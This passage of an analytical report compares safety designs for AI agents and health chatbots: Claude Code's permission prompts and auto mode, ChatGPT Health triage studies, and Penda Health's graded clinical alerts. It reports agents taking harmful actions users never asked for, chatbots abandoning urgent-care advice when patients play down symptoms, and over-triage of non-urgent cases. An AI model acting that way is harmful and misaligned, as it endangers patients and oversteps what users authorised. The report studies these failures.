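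Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how risky their work was.

### Whether permission prompts can work

The experiment may understate how carefully developers check permission prompts, so it doesn't establish that asking them is pointless. The testers were not working in their own code and had nothing to lose, and a developer whose own database is at stake would probably look harder. The testers were also being paid to complete a coding task, and each prompt interrupted that work. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual, so the study could also overstate developers' vigilance.

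Neither effect seems likely to close such a large gap. If developers working on their own projects caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still catch only about 41% of them. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because the testers approved about 83% of these commands even early in a session.

Independent surveys confirm that many developers approve requests without much thought. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, the figure was 61%. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% said they often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the rest.

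*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 107 practitioners answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% said they approved them by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they paid closer attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they do, real developers may catch more destructive commands than Anthropic's testers did, though people probably overstate their own care.

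Permission prompts are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made the effect clear. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever that script contains. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) makes the same point with "make clean", a standard command for removing temporary files. Its effect depends on the project's files, so approving the same prompt can be safe in one folder and destructive in another.

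People do better when prompts are clearer and fewer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Each request described the action in plain language. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) compared a conventional short prompt with one that restated the user's original instruction and explained the combined effect of the agent's steps.

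| Experiment | People | Requests that went too far | Share of those refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

These percentages are not directly comparable. Some of Yan's unauthorised actions were nearly harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed. More importantly, 39% of the requests in Yan's experiment and half of those in Hossain and colleagues' deserved a refusal. People who keep finding problems go on looking for them, whereas a developer may see hundreds of harmless prompts before a dangerous one. Anthropic's test was more realistic in that respect. Fuller prompts also take longer to answer. In Hossain and colleagues' study,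 the median decision took 16 seconds with the short prompt and 33 with the fullest, which would be intolerable for every command in a long session.

Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to help people block more unauthorised actions. Yan also tested a version in which a model approved some actions and passed the rest on, so people saw 10 prompts instead of 18. They blocked 53.9% of the unauthorised actions, no more than those who saw every prompt. But a session of 18 actions is probably too short to tire anyone, so this result is weak evidence about a full working day. Clinicians face a similar problem with alerts that interrupt their work, as a later section describes.

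The evidence suggests that frequent one-line prompts protect poorly against plainly dangerous commands, and that a classifier, which isn't subject to fatigue, does much better. Prompts can still help when the danger depends on what the user meant, because the user has information the classifier lacks. For example, it is worth interrupting the user to check whether old experiment files belong to a colleague, provided the prompt includes that concern.

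### From an option to the default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic argued that auto mode is at least as safe as a typical user clicking through prompts. In March, it had conceded that the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The company is therefore assuming that few users are that careful, which is plausible given the surveys.

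The other reason was convenience, since Claude can work for hours without waiting for an answer. Anthropic says that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests, though they may have been more productive to begin with. Anthropic presumably gains too, since an agent that works longer uses more of what the company sells.

Auto mode remained optional at first for Enterprise and API customers, including those who use Claude through cloud providers. Anthropic said this gave administrators time to review the change. The caution was reasonable, because a wrong approval in a large company may let Claude delete the work of colleagues who never agreed to the use of auto mode. Cost may also have mattered, because these customers were still paying for the classifier's extra processing, which Anthropic had just stopped charging to the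 other plans.

According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal and code-editor sessions in auto mode on every plan and through every provider. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Scripted runs also start in Manual mode, and Claude Code denies any action in them that would need approval unless the developer has arranged for it. Administrators can switch auto mode off altogether.

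In late October Anthropic also began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The August figures cover only Claude Code, where version control can undo many mistakes, though it can't recall an email an assistant sent to the wrong person.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users can keep auto mode on and add a rule that forces a prompt before certain commands, such as those that upload code. A developer who sees two or three such prompts a day is more likely to read them than one who sees a hundred.

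## Medical triage for patients in ChatGPT Health

If a health chatbot gives no useful answer to a person with a worsening asthma attack, they may stay at home, which could be the most dangerous choice. They may not have time to spare, whereas a user whose coding assistant blocks a harmless command usually loses a minute.

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care and where they should get it. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage is advising more urgent care than it needs. Under-triage is usually worse, because the patient may reach hospital too late for treatment to work. But over-triage wastes the patient's time and perhaps money, and lengthens the queue for everyone else, so a chatbot that sent every user to hospital would not be useful.

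When a patient describes symptoms, the safe response is usually to tell them where to get care and how soon. This is a form of escalation that the patient has to carry out. The request is legitimate and the danger comes from the illness, so refusing to answer doesn't remove the danger. Refusal also gives a person with a heart attack the same response as a person with a cold. A disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" adds a caution but doesn't tell either of them where to go.

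OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes a separate space within ChatGPT where users can connect their health data and apps. Part of the product's purpose was to judge how urgently to encourage a user to see a clinician. No clinician checks the advice before the user reads it.

### The test at Mount Sinai

Two days after the launch, researchers at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York began testing the product. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), they wrote 60 vignettes, or short descriptions of a patient, based on 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results.

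They then varied four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether someone had offered a misleading opinion ("My friend said it's nothing serious"), and whether something such as a lack of insurance made care hard to reach. With two options for each detail, every vignette had 16 variants, for a total of 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency each time. Three physicians had set the correct answers using clinical guidelines. For half the vignettes they accepted only one level, and these gave the main results:

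| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the emergencies in 33 of 64 responses, each time by advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged the non-urgent cases in 83 of 128 responses. Most of those errors were one level too high, and none sent the patient to an emergency department.

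The headline figure of 52% of emergencies missed comes from only four vignettes, each about either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin).

| Under-triaged responses | Symptoms only | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. Those 28 came from 16 variants of one vignette, so the result shows that ChatGPT Health handled this asthma case badly, not that it misses half of all emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery), and ChatGPT Health under-triaged none of them in 128 responses. Adding those responses to the other 64 would lower the under-triage rate from about half to 17%. Neither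 percentage is a good estimate for real patients, because the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers include.

The asthma answers suggest how the product went wrong. In the version with test results, the patient had slightly raised carbon dioxide. ChatGPT Health responded that this was "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast and so have low carbon dioxide, so even a small rise can be a sign of exhaustion. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the product recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is developing. That is plausible, but two conditions are weak evidence for it.

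ChatGPT Health over-triaged non-urgent cases in 95% of responses when the message described only symptoms, compared with 34% when it also included test results. In one case, the patient had a mild sore throat and no strep test. The recommendation in the answer key was to stay at home, but ChatGPT Health usually recommended seeing a doctor within two days, partly to check for strep. That advice is cautious, but it isn't unreasonable, and most people who ask a chatbot about a sore throat have no test results to share.

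The patient's race and sex had no statistically significant effect, but the test was too small to rule one out. The results are consistent with an under-triage rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

### When the crisis banner appeared

The same researchers tested when ChatGPT Health displays a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 crisis line. They used seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, again in two versions each, for a total of 14 vignettes. The banner appeared for only four vignettes and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten.

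One patient, aged 27, said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner with a direct link to immediate help appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also contained normal laboratory results. Normal blood tests don't indicate whether someone will attempt suicide. The written advice in both cases was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, so adding the test results removed only the banner.

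A separate classifier may control the banner, and a list of laboratory values may have made the message look like a routine medical question. The researchers saw only the product's output, so they couldn't confirm this. The banner also didn't appear more reliably in more severe cases. Three scenarios, covering six vignettes, described a patient who had active suicidal thoughts and had identified a method, and the banner appeared in only one of the six. It appeared more reliably for a patient who hadn't thought about a method.

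This is more convincing evidence of a fault than the asthma result, because the patient's risk is the same in both versions and so no close medical judgment is involved. No good tradeoff explains it either, since an unnecessary banner does very little harm, as with the crisis lines in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

### How the answer format changes the result

The Mount Sinai prompt resembled an exam. It told ChatGPT Health to pick one of four letters, to use only the information in the message, and to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much this setup affected the error rate. They gave one variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in four formats. These are their results for the four emergency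 vignettes:

| Wording of the question | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original, without the exam instructions | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten the way a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten the way a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

Two language models converted the free-text answers to the four-level scale. They scored every miss on the rewritten questions as "within 24–48 hours", although the advice in those answers was to be seen the same day, which the scale had no level for. For the diabetic patient without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones (acids that build up when insulin runs short) immediately, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or the patient couldn't check them.

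Across all 60 rewritten vignettes, 60% of answers were conditional in this way, making more urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question. In a real conversation the patient could reply and get revised advice, but the test ended after the first answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a test with scripted patient replies the most important missing experiment, and their own work doesn't include one.

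A conditional plan is safe only if the patient can follow it. Someone who is struggling to breathe may read the first line and close the app. Under the ketone advice, a patient who can't do the check goes to hospital, whereas "Go to hospital if your ketones are high" would leave a patient without a test kit waiting at home. A grader who reduces each reply to one letter would miss this difference.

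The answer format can shift results in either direction, so no simple adjustment can correct for it. In a smaller experiment with a different description of an asthma attack, three models chose the emergency department in 0% to 24% of trials when they had to give a letter, and in every trial when they answered freely. But with the Mount Sinai emergencies, free-text answers produced more apparent misses than letter answers.

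The physician who reviewed a sample of answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues also doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, needed an emergency department. This is one physician's opinion against that of the three who set the answer key, but if the reviewer is right, most of the 33 answers counted as errors should not have been.

### What the reply leaves standing

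Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that 52% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in their region, so their work doesn't show that the product misses fewer.

The asthma case with test results is the best example of a difference that the prompt's format can't explain, because every model received the same format. Given the original prompt, including its exam instructions, the six other models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs. ChatGPT Health answered the same prompt with "within 24–48 hours", and gave that answer in 12 of the other 15 variants. The difference might come from a weaker model, since ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5 mini, a small model, and the other six were newer.

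The six models were tested on one variant of the diabetic ketoacidosis case with test results, and they chose the emergency department every time in all four formats. ChatGPT Health also got that variant right, but it under-triaged 5 of the 16 variants. This is weaker evidence, because the six models might also have under-triaged variants they weren't tested on. The reply doesn't address the crisis banner.

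Another comparison supports the view that the product matters. OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot built for clinicians, under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies on the same benchmark (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*). All the cases it under-triaged were vignettes without test results.

### Psychiatric and respiratory emergencies

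Weilnhammer and colleagues tested 15 models on 112 psychiatric vignettes at four levels of urgency. Blood tests seldom settle how urgent a psychiatric case is. The models under-triaged emergencies in 23 of 415 responses (5.5%). In those responses, they often identified that the person was deteriorating badly but recommended a visit within 24 to 48 hours because the person had no active suicidal intent or wasn't currently violent. The models rated their confidence as high in all 23, so a user could not have spotted these mistakes by looking for signs of doubt.

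In 763 of the 786 errors across all levels, the recommended care was too urgent. Suppose 10 people with a psychiatric emergency and 100 people who need to see someone within 24 to 48 hours write to a chatbot. At the error rates in this test, the chatbot would send about nine of the 10 emergencies to immediate care, along with about 48 of the other 100 people. Those 48 do need help soon, so their trip isn't wasted, but a crisis team would see about five of them for every real emergency.

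Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. The models ranked cases in a similar order and differed mainly in where they drew the line between triage levels. But the tradeoff isn't entirely fixed. Weilnhammer and colleagues calculated a correction for each model's tendencies and applied it to new messages about the same patients. Accuracy improved, and the models caught just as many emergencies. It is unknown whether such a correction would work for new patients.

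The 5.5% is probably lower than the rate in real use. A language model wrote the test messages, which included every relevant fact and had a median length of 564 words, while a person in crisis may type one line. The researchers also tested the models through an API, so the results don't cover the filters and banners in the consumer apps.

In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots under conditions closer to ordinary use. In July 2026 they put 150 questions about breathing problems to three chatbots through their public websites. The chatbots answered in free text, and respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The physicians could accept a range of advice where more than one course was reasonable, which avoids some of the problems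 of scoring answers against a single correct letter.

Of the 50 questions that described emergencies, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11 (22%). Xiao and colleagues asked every question again about ten days later. The clinical advice was consistent for 94% of questions with ChatGPT, 89% with Gemini and 85% with Grok. A patient normally asks once, so for some questions chance determines whether the advice is safe.

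Xiao and colleagues conclude that these chatbots should not decide emergency triage on their own. But many people ask a chatbot because they have no clinician available at that moment. For them, the useful comparison is with what they would have done without the chatbot, which none of these tests measured.

### Patients who play down their symptoms

In all the tests so far, the conversation ended after the chatbot gave one answer. Real patients argue, often because they are frightened, can't afford care or don't want to lose a day's work. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested how three health chatbots already in use on WhatsApp respond when the conversation continues: one that screens people in India for a breathing-exercise programme, one on children's hearing in South Africa, and one that coaches women with diabetes in Kenya. A language model played the patients, in local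 languages and with local constraints, for up to ten exchanges per conversation.

The chatbots often recognised an emergency but withdrew their advice to seek urgent care when the user played down the symptoms. A user 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less, and the Kenyan chatbot correctly told her to get urgent care. She replied that she had felt a couple of small movements and that babies sleep a lot. The chatbot agreed that this "can be normal", although she had given it no good reason to change the advice.

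At first, the Kenyan chatbot kept to its advice in 2 of 9 scenarios of this kind. After several rounds of changes, it kept to its advice in all nine. In one conversation about bleeding in pregnancy, the user gave six different arguments against the advice, including that the bleeding had stopped and that her partner was still at work, and the chatbot did not change it.

Some of the faults were in the application layer, so new instructions to the model could not fix them, and a test of the model alone would have missed them. The software closed a conversation when the user wrote "thanks", even if the chatbot had just raised a serious concern. After the chatbot referred a case to a clinician, the software returned the user to the main menu. When one simulated mother then wrote that voices were telling her to harm her baby, neither the model nor a person received the message. The developers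 changed the software to keep such conversations open and pass them to a human operator.

The results after the fixes may be too favourable, because the developers measured success on the same kinds of scenario they were working on, and another language model did the grading. Some problems also remained. Under pressure from a parent who described signs of meningitis in a child, the improved South African chatbot refused seven times to say that it was safe to wait until morning. But it still under-triaged the child, never recommending anything more urgent than going to a clinic or pharmacy soon.

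ChatGPT Health has not had a comparable public test. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a misleading opinion from a friend or relative could change its advice in borderline cases. The advice shifted in 13% of responses with such a remark and 3% without. Nearly all the shifted answers stayed within the range the physicians accepted, and 21 of the 40 shifts in total were towards less urgent care. One remark in an opening message is much milder pressure than a patient's repeated requests for permission to stay at home.

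User ratings are unlikely to reveal this problem. Mittal and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so a patient who has persuaded the chatbot that their symptoms are not an emergency may rate it highly.

### Whether disclaimers change what people do

Medical disclaimers have become rare in chatbots' answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 common medical questions, asking each question three times. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

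The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 2025 figure from four, so the exact size of the fall depends on which models the researchers chose. They counted only statements that the model isn't a medical professional or can't give medical advice. "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count, although it is more useful to a patient. They also used APIs, which leave out any notice an app displays around the chat. Even so, over all the years, disclaimers appeared in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies, where a mistake could do the most damage, compared with 12.6% of answers about mental health.

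Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the question. They argue that people may mistake a fluent reply for advice approved by a clinician. But their study counted disclaimers and did not test their effect on readers. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite evidence that people follow medical advice from chatbots whatever its quality, and argue that a product with a disclaimer still works as a triage service for the people who consult it. In the experiment on policy messages by Gallegos and colleagues, described in the section on companion chatbots, readers who believed the AI label were persuaded just as much. None of these studies directly tested the effect of a medical disclaimer, but together they give little reason to expect a large effect.

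A general disclaimer also gives the patient equal reason to doubt good and bad advice. Doubt might help if the patient has been wrongly advised to wait two days, but it gives a reluctant patient an excuse to stay at home when the advice to go to hospital is right. Xiao and colleagues note that a disclaimer doesn't remove the risk when the main recommendation is wrong.

Clinicians use safety-netting, which means telling patients what should make them seek help sooner. A chatbot could do the same by writing, "If you can't finish a sentence, or your inhaler stops helping, call an ambulance." This is more useful than "I am not a doctor" because it gives the patient a way to catch the chatbot's mistake as the illness develops.

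People seem to respond to specific advice about where to go for care. Cheng (2026), writing for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which an AI symptom checker reduced patients' uncertainty and promoted more appropriate use of health services. Patients will presumably follow bad advice too, so a company can help them more by improving the recommendation than by attaching a warning to it.

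### Changes to ChatGPT Health since the test

OpenAI has replaced the model that the Mount Sinai researchers tested. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, also available to free users, was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. OpenAI had physicians write answers to typical health questions, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then compared these with the models' answers, 3,500 responses in all. They found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or a needed referral less often than older models or the physicians who wrote answers.

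That is a demanding comparison, and the result is encouraging. But OpenAI did not publish under-triage or over-triage rates, so its result can't be compared with the 33 of 64. The closest independent figure is the 8% that Xiao and colleagues measured for ChatGPT-5.5 a few weeks later, but they covered only breathing problems and tested ordinary ChatGPT rather than ChatGPT Health.

The two products have since become more similar. On 23 July OpenAI opened the health features to adults across the United States and let users bring their connected data into any chat. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 70% of health conversations among people with early access had taken place outside the dedicated space. A safeguard that worked only in the health space would have missed most of those conversations, so triage has to work in the general chatbot, which more than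 300 million people a week use for health questions.

By default, ChatGPT asks permission before it uses connected medical records or Apple Health data, though users can choose to always allow access. These data could improve triage. In the Mount Sinai test, adding findings such as laboratory results raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, mostly by reducing needless doctor's visits. In emergencies, however, under-triage was slightly more common with the findings than without them.

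Connected records also make the banner fault more important. In January, the banner disappeared when a suicidal patient's message included normal blood test results, and ChatGPT can now add such results to a conversation itself. This might also hide the banner, depending on what the software that controls it reads. OpenAI did not mention the problem in its June and July announcements.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that health chatbots may need safety testing before release, as medical devices do. Repeating their test would take much less effort, because they published all the vignettes and collected the original 960 responses in three days. OpenAI could run the vignettes on the current product, add a "same day" level to the scale and allow follow-up questions from the model before it answers.

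## Graded alerts for clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. AI advice there goes to the treating clinician, who can ignore it, whereas a patient who asks ChatGPT Health for advice at home may have nobody to notice a mistake. Penda had to decide which warnings should interrupt the clinician.

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. Penda built AI Consult to catch these clinicians' mistakes, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), a team from Penda and OpenAI, describe the tool and its first large test in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*.

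### Green, yellow and red

AI Consult runs whenever the clinician finishes a key part of the patient's electronic record, such as the main complaint, the diagnosis or the medicines. OpenAI says the notes sent to the tool contain no information that identifies the patient. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

| Level | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
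|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell | Nothing, though they can open the advice |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up | Read and acknowledge it before going on |

Acknowledging a red alert doesn't oblige the clinician to follow it. They can leave the plan as it is, or change it and have AI Consult check it again. In one case, a red alert led a clinician to remove an antibiotic that the patient didn't need.

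An earlier version of the tool ran only when clinicians clicked a button, which they did in about 60% of visits. The new version checks every visit, so it could produce so many alerts that clinicians stop reading them, as programmers do with permission prompts.

Penda controlled the number of alerts mainly through the instructions and examples in the model's prompt. In early tests, AI Consult issued red alerts whenever details of the patient's history were missing. It was reasonable to request these details, but recording them all would have changed note-taking too much for busy clinics, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It kept the red alert for missing vital signs, because clinicians need vital signs to choose tests and diagnose patients.

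Other problems came from the interface. Closing one red alert could trigger a check of a half-written note, which produced another red alert. Penda added the yellow level because the first design had only pop-ups, and the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would arrive. It also moved the checks earlier, because by the time a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

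### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to about half the clinicians in 15 clinics, choosing them at random within each clinic. The analysis covers 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without. Their visits add up to 39,579, although the paper's abstract gives 39,849. The first month was for learning the tool, and the main results cover visits from 1 March.

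A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits across both periods without knowing that the study concerned an AI tool. They scored four aspects of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The error rates in this table are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
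|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

The tool prevented roughly one treatment error in every 14 visits, but the physicians still found treatment errors in about half the visits of clinicians who had it. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement on treatment errors was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

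A bigger concern is that the physicians judged the notes without seeing the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, so it could improve the ratings without improving the care. The largest gain was in history and examination, where fuller notes would help the ratings most. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) investigated this concern with a similar tool in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, read a language model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. This shows that ratings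 of notes can overstate a tool's benefit. It doesn't prove that Penda's gains were only in the notes, because the Kano tool didn't use AI Consult's colours and the health workers weren't treating the patients.

### How coaching changed the response to red alerts

Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of all visits in which the last check of at least one part of the record was red. AI Consult also ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda could compare the groups. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so displaying the alerts made little difference.

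Penda found several reasons. Many simultaneous checks had slowed the software, so advice arrived late. Some clinicians wrote up the visit after the patient had gone to collect medicines. Penda sped up the software and coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit. It also appointed a colleague at each clinic to help the others, and told each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'.

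The "left in red" rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among those without it. The tool reduced treatment errors by 4.3% in the first month, with a confidence interval that included no effect, and by 12.7% in the main period.

These rates give a rough estimate of how often clinicians fixed a problem after a red alert. By the end, about 35% of visits with AI Consult had a red result on the first check of some part of the record, and 20% still had one at the last check, so clinicians fixed the problem in about two-fifths of these visits. Without the alerts, 45% to 50% of visits started red and 40% ended red, so clinicians fixed only a tenth to a fifth of them while completing their notes. The estimate is rough because a part of the record that starts green or yellow can turn red later.

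The share of visits that started red also fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. They may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or just learned what to write in a note to avoid a red alert. Ranking clinicians by their red alerts encourages them to learn both.

It also rewards clinicians for satisfying the software when the software is wrong. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment alert was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. Errors were more common in red visits, but by the physicians' ratings about a third of those visits had no treatment error. The colour was unrelated to the error rate for the choice of tests.

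### Whether patients did better

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those treated by clinicians with AI Consult, 3.8% said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated by clinicians without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, as the study was too small to detect an effect of this size. Only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who hadn't, perhaps because they were pleased to get the medicine.

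Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, including reports of one death in each group. In the group without access to AI Consult, a young adult with chest pain died. The tool had produced several red alerts about the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. In the group with access, an infant with low oxygen died in the first month, after the tool had recommended oxygen. Red alerts did not yet appear reliably on screen, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Penda found no report in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

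A later trial measured patient outcomes (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

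Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups drew different proportions of their patients from each clinic. For example, one clinic supplied 585 patients to the control group and 90 to the AI Consult group.

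The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is still possible. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

As in Kano, the notes improved more clearly than the outcomes. Six Kenyan family physicians rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool. The share of patients with a fever given antibiotics did not change significantly, but across all patients, antibiotic spending fell by about $0.15 per patient, while the model cost $0.04 per patient to run.

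### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

The same physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the physicians thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 72% of cases. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, so these figures are closer to what another clinic could expect from the software without Penda's coaching.

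Older hospital software warns prescribers about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and clinicians override most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. At two Saudi hospitals, clinicians overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. The software there produced more than three alerts for every medicine ordered for inpatients.

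Clinicians are often right to override an alert, for example when the patient has already taken the same drugs together safely. In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, reviewers considered between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. But frequent false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the ones that matter, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains.

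Penda's clinicians completely ignored fewer than a quarter of the red alerts in the trial. That looks much better than the results for older software, but the comparison is loose because clinicians can follow part of AI Consult's advice, whereas studies of older software usually record an alert as either accepted or overridden. Keeping moderate concerns out of the pop-ups probably helps, but neither Penda study compared the graded design with one that interrupts for every concern. Some clinicians still complained of alert fatigue. One kept getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

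Clinicians can also accept advice they should reject. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when clinicians still had to request the advice. It found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, the tool's advice fully removed a risk that had been in the clinician's first draft.

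Penda's own earlier audit of 100 cases found no unsafe advice. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the sample would almost certainly have included some, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards or saw different versions of the tool.

### Medical-device rules for clinicians' and patients' software

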